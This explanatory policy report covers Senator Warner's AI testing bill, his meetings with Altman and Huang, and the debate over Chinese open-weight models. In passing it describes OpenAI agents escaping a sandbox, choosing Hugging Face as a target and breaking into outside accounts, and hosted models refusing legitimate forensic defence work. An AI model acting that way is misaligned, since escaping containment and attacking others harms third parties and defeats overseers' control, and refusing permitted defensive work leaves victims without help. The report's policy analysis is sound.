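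Other critics could reasonably object that the bill is too weak. Warner compared it to drug and car safety, but the US government can refuse to approve a drug, and carmakers must meet binding standards and can face compulsory recalls. His bill contains nothing equivalent. The best reply is that early testing would still give operators of critical infrastructure time to repair flaws before attackers got the same model. That helps with cyber risks, but it helps much less if a model can assist with a biological weapon, because software updates can't protect people from one.

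Giving the weights to the NSA also creates risks. The agency would hold copies of several companies' most valuable secrets, which would attract foreign spies. It also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that excels at finding flaws would help it do so. The bill doesn't limit how long the NSA may keep the weights or what else it may do with them. In June, Warner worried that officials would use testing partnerships for partisan ends. His bill has a separate programme for sharing threat information, and it forbids the NSA from excluding companies from that programme over their political views, but the testing section has no such protection.

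The case for the NSA is that it has secure facilities and people who know how to attack networks. The obvious civilian alternative is Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its director left in July after three months in the job, according to Lau and colleagues.

People also disagree about which models the rules should cover. Warner's definition is vague, and almost any strong model "could be modified" to do something dangerous. A fixed threshold is easier to follow but goes out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and the Commerce Department can raise that number but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than that, the law would not cover those models.

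### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Warner's had no co-sponsor when he introduced it, and in late August PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, still listed it as introduced. On 24 September Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety testing before release, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). Passing a bill this way normally requires unanimous consent, so a single objection can stop it. The attempt does not seem to have succeeded.

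Neither House bill appears to have passed the House. On 6 August, Lieu argued that Congress had to pass the AI Kill Switch Act that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to debate and amend that bill in September. He hoped to add language on containment in response to the breach (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

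Warner's proposals competed with many others in Congress. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by mid-September. Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that went further than Warner's. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

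King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their existing form before the session ended. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if a bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

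## Did Warner call the meetings, and was there one meeting or two?

Huang met Warner on Tuesday 28 July, apparently without Altman. On 29 July, Warner's office still expected Altman to come, but no published report seems to confirm that he did. Nobody involved appears to have said publicly who asked for the meetings. The claim that Warner invited the two men comes from a news site that gave no source.

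### The announcement on 27 July

On Monday 27 July, a spokesperson for Warner announced that both chief executives would meet him in Washington that week, according to Reuters. The spokesperson did not say what they would discuss. Reuters did not report who had proposed the meetings or whether the two men would come together.

The opening sentence of the Reuters story was easy to misread. It covered both executives, which could suggest a single meeting, although Reuters wrote "meetings" further down. It also placed the talks "following OpenAI's disclosure" of the July breach. The talks did come after the disclosure, but a reader could easily assume the breach prompted them. Reuters probably made that connection itself, since the spokesperson gave no agenda.

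The News International's *Sam Altman and top senate democrat to hold high-stakes AI security talks* (2026), published in Pakistan the same day, mentioned Altman but not Huang. It said talks of this kind cover subjects from disinformation to supply chains, but did not attribute any of those subjects to Warner's office or OpenAI. The list looks like a general guess at what a senator on the Intelligence Committee might ask about.

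The invitation first appears in The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, published a day after the announcement. Under the headline, the site wrote that Warner "has invited the two chief executives to Washington". It cited his spokesperson as confirming the plans, but gave no source for the invitation. It also used both "the meeting" and "the Warner meetings", and wrote at the end that the two men had "booked time with the senator", which would mean they had approached him.

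Reuters' claim that Altman and Huang would meet Warner is therefore much better supported than The Next Web's claim that he invited them. Reuters attributed its claim to an unnamed spokesperson for Warner's office, which was in a position to know. Warner is especially unlikely to have invited Altman "to Washington", because OpenAI had announced Altman's trip six days before Warner's office announced the meetings.

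### Why each man was in Washington

OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters in Washington on 21 July that Altman would brief the administration and members of Congress the following week. Part of the meetings would cover a new family of models and their effect on work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. The article does not mention Warner or the breach, which OpenAI disclosed the same day.

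The trip also fell just before the 1 August deadline for the government's voluntary review process, in which OpenAI had a direct interest. When reporters asked Altman on 29 July when the next model would come out, he answered, "That's part of what we're here to talk about." PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) quotes the remark from Politico.

Altman had made a similar round of visits less than two months earlier, evidently without a security incident to prompt it. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Altman was due at the White House and at meetings with members of both parties in both chambers, including congressional leaders and members of committees that deal with AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Heads to Capitol Hill, White House for Meetings* (2026).

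By 28 July, though, OpenAI's plans for the week included security. Tolomia (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang are heading to Capitol Hill*, relayed CNBC's report that Altman would preview the next models, respond to lawmakers' concerns about cybersecurity and open-weight models, and explain how AI agents were changing productivity at work. The cybersecurity concerns presumably included the breach, but they could also have covered what new models would let hackers do.

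An Nvidia spokesperson gave a different reason for Huang's trip, saying he was there to discuss the company's support for "American leadership in AI, including in open source", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026), another Bloomberg report. On 27 July, the day before Huang saw Warner, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3 model up for public download. The model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some in the industry feared that Washington would respond by restricting open-weight models in general. On 24 July Huang had shared a joint letter against such restrictions, and Nvidia published another on 27 July.

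Warner had his own reasons to see both men. His testing bill would apply to OpenAI, and his seat on the Banking Committee gave him a say in the export controls that limit where Nvidia can sell its chips. He had already spoken with OpenAI employees by 23 July, so he did not need Altman for a first account of the breach, but meeting Altman would still have let him question the person who could commit the company to changes.

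### Who met whom, and when

Several reports from that week describe plans, and later articles sometimes repeated a plan after its date had passed. The table separates planned meetings from those that news outlets reported took place.

| Date (2026) | Meeting | Plan or completed? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 27 July | Altman and Huang with Warner, "this week" | Plan, from Warner's spokesperson | Reuters |
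| Tue 28 July | Huang with Warner | Completed; both men spoke about it afterwards | The Straits Times |
| Tue 28 July | Huang with Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Completed | The Straits Times |
| By 28 July | Huang with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Completed, according to an unnamed person; Nvidia declined to comment | The Straits Times |
| Wed 29 July | Altman with Senators Raphael Warnock (Democrat, Georgia) and Bernie Moreno (Republican, Ohio) | Completed, according to the senators' spokespeople | Rozen |
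| Wed 29 July | Altman with Senator Jon Husted (Republican, Ohio) | Completed | The American Bazaar |
| Wed 29 July | Altman with Warner | Still a plan, from Warner's spokesperson | Rozen |
| Wed 29 or Thu 30 July | Altman with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Plan on 28 July; later reported as completed, with no day given | Semafor; PYMNTS |
| Later that week | Altman with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles | Plan, from Altman | PYMNTS |
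| Thu 30 July | Altman with Warner | Still described as a plan | The American Bazaar |

Huang's meeting with Warner is the best documented. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) reported at 3:37 p.m. on Tuesday that the two had discussed open-source models. The Straits Times reported remarks each made afterwards, also about open models. Neither outlet said Altman was present.

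The next day, Warner's spokesperson told Reuters that Altman was "expected to meet" the senator (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). The spokesperson would have had little reason to say that if Altman had attended the Tuesday meeting. Semafor's source had also said Altman's appointments with the administration were on Wednesday and Thursday, so he may not have been in Washington on Tuesday.

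The evidence therefore strongly suggests that the meetings were separate. Huang could have returned later in the week for a joint session, but there appears to be no published account of one.

It is harder to say whether Altman and Warner met at all. On Thursday 30 July, The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) still listed their talks as scheduled. But that article draws on other outlets' reports and may only have repeated what Reuters knew on Wednesday, so it is weak evidence that the meeting had not yet happened. The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to meet Trump officials after Rogue AI agent incident* (2026), published the same day, also described Altman's talks in Washington as still to come.

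Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), published on 2 August, looked back on Altman's week. It described what he had told administration officials and reporters, but did not mention Warner.

Altman probably did see Warner. The senator's office confirmed the plan on two different days, Altman was at the Capitol on the second of them, and no outlet seems to have reported a cancellation. Warner spoke to reporters after seeing Huang, and the meeting with Altman may be unconfirmed only because nobody spoke to them afterwards. Any account of what Altman told Warner that week is still a guess.

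### Did the breach bring them there?

The order of events makes it look as if the breach prompted the meetings. OpenAI disclosed the breach on a Tuesday, Warner cited it that Thursday as a reason for government testing, and his office announced the meetings the following Monday. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had been in "a lot of meetings" about the hack, but that it was not the focus of his talks with senators that day.

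In Altman's case, the main evidence against this explanation is Lehane's announcement on 21 July, but it does not quite prove that the trip came first. People at OpenAI had known about the breach since 20 July, and the company had an obvious interest in presenting the trip as a preview of new products.

Still, it would be hard to arrange a week of meetings with cabinet secretaries and members of Congress in a single day. Altman had good reasons to come anyway, since OpenAI had a model awaiting release and the government was about to decide how it would review such models. Axios later reported that his main topic with the administration was a preview of Astra, OpenAI's next family of models. Axios did not identify its source, and the claim does not cover his meetings with senators.

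The breach may have affected the choice of Warner more than the trip itself. Lehane had mentioned lawmakers in general, and OpenAI could have added Warner to the list after his statement of 23 July, or Warner could have asked for a meeting once he knew Altman was coming. The Next Web wrote that the meeting was arranged "only days after" the breach, but again gave no source. If it was arranged before the breach, the breach changed only what the two men were likely to discuss.

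The breach explains much less about Huang's visit. Nvidia had no reported part in it, and both accounts of his conversation with Warner are about open models. Huang would have had enough reason to come to Washington that week because of a dispute over a Chinese competitor. Reuters seems to have mentioned him alongside the breach mainly because Warner's spokesperson had confirmed his meeting and Altman's at the same time.

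Warner does not seem to have formally summoned either man, since no outlet reported a subpoena or a hearing. He may have invited them informally, but Huang was willing to turn senators down. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had invited Huang in June to appear publicly before the Banking Committee, and on the day he saw Warner she complained that he had not agreed to testify. Huang also visited Schiff and Lutnick on the trip, which looks more like a round of appointments that Nvidia had requested.

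Both executives probably planned to be in Washington for their own reasons, and Warner agreed to see them while they were there. The breach made Altman's appointment more urgent and drew press attention to both. Public records are unlikely to settle who contacted whom first. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so reporters cannot use it to obtain Warner's calendar or his staff's emails. The lobbying reports that companies must file name the chamber of Congress they contacted, but not the individual senator.

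## What did Jensen Huang discuss with Warner?

Huang and Warner discussed open-weight AI models on 28 July, and Huang apparently argued that the United States needs them for its security. Warner told reporters afterwards that it might be too late to stop their spread. Neither man fully described the conversation, but Huang had campaigned publicly on the subject for a week, so his arguments are well known.

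### What the two men said afterwards

The fullest account is a Bloomberg article that The Straits Times reprinted. Huang spoke briefly to reporters after his visits to Warner and Adam Schiff. "We need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety," he said of American industry, adding that open models were important for "the vibrancy of the whole industry". It is unclear which points he had made to which senator.

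According to the article, Warner found Huang's argument compelling, but the reason he gave was practical. Chinese models like Kimi had come out, more American companies were turning to open source, and he said, "I'm not sure this is a genie we can put back in the bottle". He doubted that restrictions would work, but that doesn't mean he agreed that open models make the country safer. His remark also leaves room for milder measures, such as testing the models or keeping them out of government systems.

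Schiff does not appear to have commented publicly. The Washington Examiner described Huang's trip as an attempt to calm concerns about open-source models and Chinese competition. Neither outlet said whether the two men talked about the July breach, Warner's testing bill or chip exports.

### Kimi K3 and the proposed curbs

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, eleven days before it released the weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, wrote that it could compete with Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, in some coding tests. Kimi cost $15 per million output tokens (the pieces of words that a model produces), compared with $50 for Fable 5 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model. Kimi therefore stood out among Chinese models more for its ability than its price. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports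 that shares in Nvidia and other chip companies fell because investors feared that more efficient models would weaken the case for building so many data centres.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building Kimi by distilling Anthropic's technology. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Kratsios also said Moonshot had probably trained its models on Nvidia chips. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade restrictions against Chinese firms that carried out "industrial-scale distillation attacks". The Commerce Department told Axios that it was investigating possible export violations involving Nvidia's Blackwell chips (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026).

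The White House also considered measures against American users of Chinese models, including making them guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Axios. Officials reportedly feared that China could use the models for surveillance, or that cheap competition could threaten American AI companies.

The administration was divided. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said a complete ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, thought officials might also worry about harming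 start-ups that rely on the models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

### The open letter of 24 July

Huang shared the letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", on 24 July in his first post on X. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* reproduces the text and lists its 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, the security firm CrowdStrike, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

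Many of them had commercial reasons to sign. Tom's Hardware noted that the model developers on the list, such as Meta and Mistral, already published weights. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had argued publicly that open models could help businesses control their AI spending, according to CTech's *Nvidia and Microsoft push Washington to protect open AI models*.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not among the original signatories. OpenAI backed the letter within two days, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", but did not explicitly oppose a ban. OpenAI had also warned Washington about the risks of strong Chinese open models, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used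 his first ever X post* (2026).

It could take both positions because the letter never mentions China or Moonshot. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and pay for shared datasets and tests. They defended distillation as a common technique and wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with unlawful copying. But the curbs under discussion mostly targeted Chinese models, and the government could in principle restrict those without restricting American open models.

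Huang was more direct. He had told Axios on 21 July that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models, which he called "excellent". This put him at odds with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Nvidia's customers. Lichtenberg also pointed to an awkward overlap with Beijing. A week before the letter, President Xi Jinping had presented China as the champion of openness in AI in a speech in Shanghai.

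Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, the day before Huang met Warner. The companies in the alliance promised to work on the security of open models. They included Palantir, IBM, CrowdStrike, SpaceX and Hugging Face, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026). Nvidia asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and called for rigorous evaluation and clear rules against malicious use.

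### Huang's security argument

Huang assumes that attackers will have powerful AI whatever the United States does. He told Axios that Anthropic should offer Mythos, its restricted model for cyber defence, to everyone, because "open models are available anyhow". If attackers have such models, defenders need equally good ones to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can adapt it to its systems without persuading a supplier that its work is legitimate.

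He also argues that openness makes the models themselves safer because outside researchers can examine them, expose their weaknesses and build defences. The letter's signatories compared open models to open-source software, which underlies most of the internet and has benefited from decades of public scrutiny.

Huang also worries about dependence on a few suppliers. If everyone used one model, he said, it would be "one single point of attack, one single source of failure". A supplier can also withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June under the export control directive, but it cannot take back a model that a company has already downloaded. Huang did not oppose all such controls, but he said in June that the government had to be "very specific about the risk" before imposing them, Fortune (2026) reported.

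The comparison with open-source software is the weakest part of this argument. A programmer can read source code and work out what each line does, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in the same way. Researchers can test an open model as often as they like and study its internal workings, which is more than most closed models allow, but they could still miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Problems are also harder to fix, because there is no faulty line to correct and developers often have to train the model further.

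The argument about suppliers is stronger, but a downloaded model protects a company only until it needs a better one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that new Chinese licences required some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing had also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep using its old copy but might soon fall behind attackers with newer models.

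### Hugging Face and the Chinese model

The July breach gave Huang a real example. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack log using leading models that their developers offer as online services. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The services' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

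Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. It ran the model on its own computers, so the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face wrote that an AI-based monitoring system raised the alarm and that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did the forensic analysis afterwards. It did not name the model behind the monitoring system, but some accounts, including Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), credited GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack too.

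The episode strongly supports Huang's claim that defenders benefit from a model they control. It is weaker evidence that they need a Chinese model, or even an open one. Anthropic's safeguards caused the problem, and the company could have solved it with a quick way to verify victims of an attack and relax the safeguards for them. Sacks thought American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models "handle without issue". Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

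A good enough American open-weight model would have served equally well. Nvidia had released one, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June. Tom's Hardware reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 47.7 on its intelligence index, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. Many American companies that wanted an open model therefore had a good reason to choose a Chinese one.

Hugging Face has a stake in defending open models because its business depends on people sharing them. It also signed Huang's letter and joined his alliance. Still, its account of the refusals is specific, and it published that account before it knew that an American company's closed models were behind the attack.

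The letter, published three days after OpenAI's disclosure, warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as OpenAI's had just done. But the breach also helps Huang's opponents. OpenAI could then deactivate the prototype that did most of the damage. If it had been an open-weight model, other people could have kept running their copies. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse to handle attack code, which would also make it useful to criminals.

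### Objections and replies

Huang's letter conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that open models help defenders enough to justify the risk. Whether they do depends on how quickly defenders act. A large technology company may fix a flaw within days of finding it, but a hospital or a small water utility may take months, and an attacker with the same model could find the flaw in the meantime.

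Attackers can also remove an open model's safeguards. The House committee estimated that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Chinese models often had weak safeguards already. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). Weak safeguards matter most when the user is an amateur, because a skilled attacker could remove stronger ones anyway.

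The risk grew after Huang's visit. In September, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It said the model was on a par with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committee, which relayed the claim, did not name the developer in its summary, and American labs have a commercial interest in such warnings. But the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

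South Korea may already have seen the consequences. Over several days in late September and early October, attackers broke into some of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committee cited public reports that the attacker had used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are the clearest case for the objection, although a skilled attacker might have managed them with other tools.

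Another worry is that a Chinese model could contain something harmful that its users do not notice. Huang told Axios it was a "misconception" that downloaded models gave Beijing a backdoor, because companies can customise them and run them in secure sandboxes. He is largely right about data, since a model on an isolated American server cannot easily send information to China. Even the House chairmen agreed that running models in the United States substantially reduces that risk.

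But a sandbox does not protect a company from bad output. If a coding model sometimes wrote subtly insecure software, staff would carry the flaws out of the sandbox when they used the code. The House investigators warned that ordinary tests might not reveal such differences in Chinese models. Huang recommended sandboxes on the same day OpenAI disclosed that its agent had escaped from one.

Nvidia would profit if Huang won the argument. "Free AI should be great for chips," he told Axios. His opponents OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if the government restricted their cheapest competitors. Huang suggested that some companies, which he did not name, were raising safety concerns in the hope of regulations "to their advantage". Government testing is therefore a better guide to the risks than either side's claims. CNAS called for more such testing and argued against both banning Chinese models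 and ignoring the dangers.

### Chip exports and the hearing Huang declined

Warner's "genie" remark was a considerable concession, because he had long been wary of Chinese technology. In 2023 he and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the RESTRICT Act, which would have let the Commerce Department block technology from China and other foreign adversaries, but it did not pass. In August 2025 he was one of six Democratic senators who urged Trump to reconsider letting Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

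It did not commit him to Huang's position on chips. If Washington cannot stop people from copying Chinese models that are already online, it has more reason to control the processors that developers need to build the next ones, because it can stop those shipments at the border. CNAS argued similarly in August that the United States should directly weaken China's AI developers, which it accused of smuggling American-designed chips and using foreign data centres to get round export controls.

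Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, had wanted to question Huang about this in public at the 11 June hearing on AI, which he declined to attend. On the day he met Warner, she objected to a private dinner he was due to have with Republican senators that evening, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026). She wanted to know why Nvidia was trying to sell advanced chips to China, and whether Huang had lobbied senators to kill bipartisan bills that would keep those chips from the Chinese military. She did not say what reason he had given for not attending the hearing.

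Huang had also met Republican senators behind closed doors in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that most of those who attended would not discuss the conversation, though Mike Rounds of South Dakota called it "a very healthy discussion to have". Huang was willing to talk to Congress but preferred to do it in private. His meeting with Warner was also private, though Warner told reporters something about it. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). In early December, Bell (2026) reported in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* that Huang had eventually testified to the committee.

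### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published the most detailed official study of how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They began in April, three months before Kimi K3, with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in the week of Huang's visit, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

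Their findings support Warner's view that the models would be hard to remove. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending is a poor measure of how widely businesses use the models (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

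The chairmen drew a different conclusion from Warner's. They compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after a House committee warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argued that the government should act now because removal would only get harder. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

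The comparison is imperfect. Huawei's equipment was expensive to replace because workers had to take it down and install something else, whereas a company can often switch models by changing its software, as DoorDash could for most of its models. But inspectors can find a radio on a mast more easily than they can trace a model that someone has modified, renamed and built into another product.

Huang and the chairmen agreed on the need for an American alternative to Chinese models. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigators concluded that American policy had left companies to choose between expensive closed models at home and cheap, capable ones from China. Their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. Huang had asked for much the same thing in July, although he also wanted companies to remain free to use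 the Chinese models. As of early December, the government does not appear to have imposed a general ban on them.

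## What did Altman tell senators about the breach and his next models?

Altman told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed the hack with senators "a little bit", but that it was not the focus of their meetings. He had come mainly to preview Astra, OpenAI's next family of models. Nobody appears to have published an account of what he told Warner, if the two met. The public information comes from Altman's exchanges with reporters that week and from later interviews.

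### The conversations on 29 July

Altman met at least three senators that day: Raphael Warnock, Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted. He told reporters afterwards that they had talked about the next model and "what it's going to take for America to remain excited about AI". PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that he also said he had not discussed specific legislative proposals. If so, they did not discuss Warner's testing bill or the AI Kill Switch Act, both about a week old.

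Altman said little about the breach in public. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems, he replied, "I mean there could be, yeah." When the reporter asked whether the company was looking into them, Altman said "Thank you" and moved on, according to Kanchwala in *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. OpenAI had disclosed the day before that its models had entered accounts on four outside services, so he was conceding only that there might be others.

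Altman also came to brief Lutnick, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. These officials mattered more to Astra's release than any senator did. The administration was finishing its voluntary review process, and CNBC reported that Altman had already seen the proposed framework. The executive order did not let officials refuse permission for a release, but Anthropic's experience in June had shown that they could stop one in other ways. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pushing for government approval to release its most powerful model.

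### Why the preview drew criticism

Altman would not tell reporters what Astra could do. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of the model was behind advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and related fields, Axios reported. A month later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its safety policy. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was much better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July breach.

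Altman was therefore seeking support for a model with stronger hacking abilities about a week after OpenAI admitted that Sol had helped break into another company. The Next Web considered the timing awkward because the agent's escape undercut OpenAI's case for lighter regulation.

Some safety experts thought the breach itself might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. A model qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The agents in July chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, which fits part of that description, but it is debatable whether Hugging Face's systems counted as hardened. OpenAI evidently did not rate either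 model in the breach as Critical, since it later described Astra as the first to receive that rating.

The company paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident to improve isolation and monitoring. Altman mentioned a pause on a podcast on 28 July, so it was probably still in effect when he described Astra to the senators.

Some of the criticism was aimed at the wrong model. On 26 July, *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) wrongly described the model that Altman would present as the one that had hacked Hugging Face. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI did not explain until two days later that the stronger model in the breach was a separate research prototype. In September, it stated that Astra had not been involved. But OpenAI had trained both models, and in July outsiders could not check whether Astra behaved any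 better.

There was still a good case for the briefing, because officials needed to learn about Astra before reviewing it, and a delay would have left them less prepared. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had also argued on 21 July that cybersecurity specialists in the United States and allied countries needed access to the leading models, Claims Journal reported. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's push for approval, because the company had not yet published its investigation of the breach.

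### Did Altman change his mind about regulation?

On his visit to Washington in early June, Altman urged Congress not to require companies to get federal approval before releasing a model. He instead wanted lawmakers to put more money into testing at the Commerce Department and the government to add experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes these details to people familiar with his message.

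OpenAI backed mandatory evaluations in a policy paper that week, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". It wanted civilian scientists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee frontier model safety, but Trump had just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Altman still praised Trump's order on social media. Lehane was more cautious, telling reporters that many details remained unclear and that he expected the relationship between AI companies and the government to evolve, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

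OpenAI could consistently support mandatory evaluations and oppose mandatory approval, because a company can be required to let the government examine its model without having to wait for permission to release it. Warner's bill works this way, so Altman's objection in June did not obviously apply to it. OpenAI's preference for civilian testers suggests it would have objected more to Warner's choice of the NSA.

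On 29 July, Altman did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting of frontier models. He said it was important for the federal government to be able to test models with new levels of capability, according to Politico. That is weaker than OpenAI's position in June, because the government can already test any model whose developer agrees.

The same evening, Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that Altman supported "legislation to slow AI development" and that OpenAI had "changed tack" after the breach. Semafor did not quote him, and his published remarks are milder. He told reporters he was "certainly" supportive of legislation on cybersecurity guardrails. When a reporter asked whether he planned to discuss slowing AI development with the administration, he answered, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", and preferred to speak of "the need to pace it as the models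 get more capable". On the podcast the day before, he had said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to protect itself against what new models could do.

Semafor may have combined his support for a cybersecurity law with his remarks about pacing. No published quotation appears to show him endorsing a law to slow AI. Still, "pacing" and "slowing" differ less than he implied, because pacing a fast-moving industry sometimes requires slowing it down.

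On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. According to Axios, he had also talked with the White House about building such tools and wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control them.

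Altman's positions in June and July do not directly contradict each other. He could oppose a licence for every new model and still want the government to be able to slow the whole industry in an emergency. But it would be hard to create one power without some of the other. To make every laboratory slow down, the government must be able to stop individual companies from training or releasing specific models, and in June Altman had asked Congress not to make releases depend on federal consent. He had probably moved towards accepting more government control, but not as far as Semafor suggested.

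OpenAI had also supported some kinds of regulation before the breach. In June it was urging key states to pass matching AI laws that would together work like a national standard, Semafor reported. In July Lehane said the company was backing a Massachusetts proposal that would require the largest developers to do more to identify catastrophic risks. Uniform state laws would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because it would not have to follow different rules in each state.

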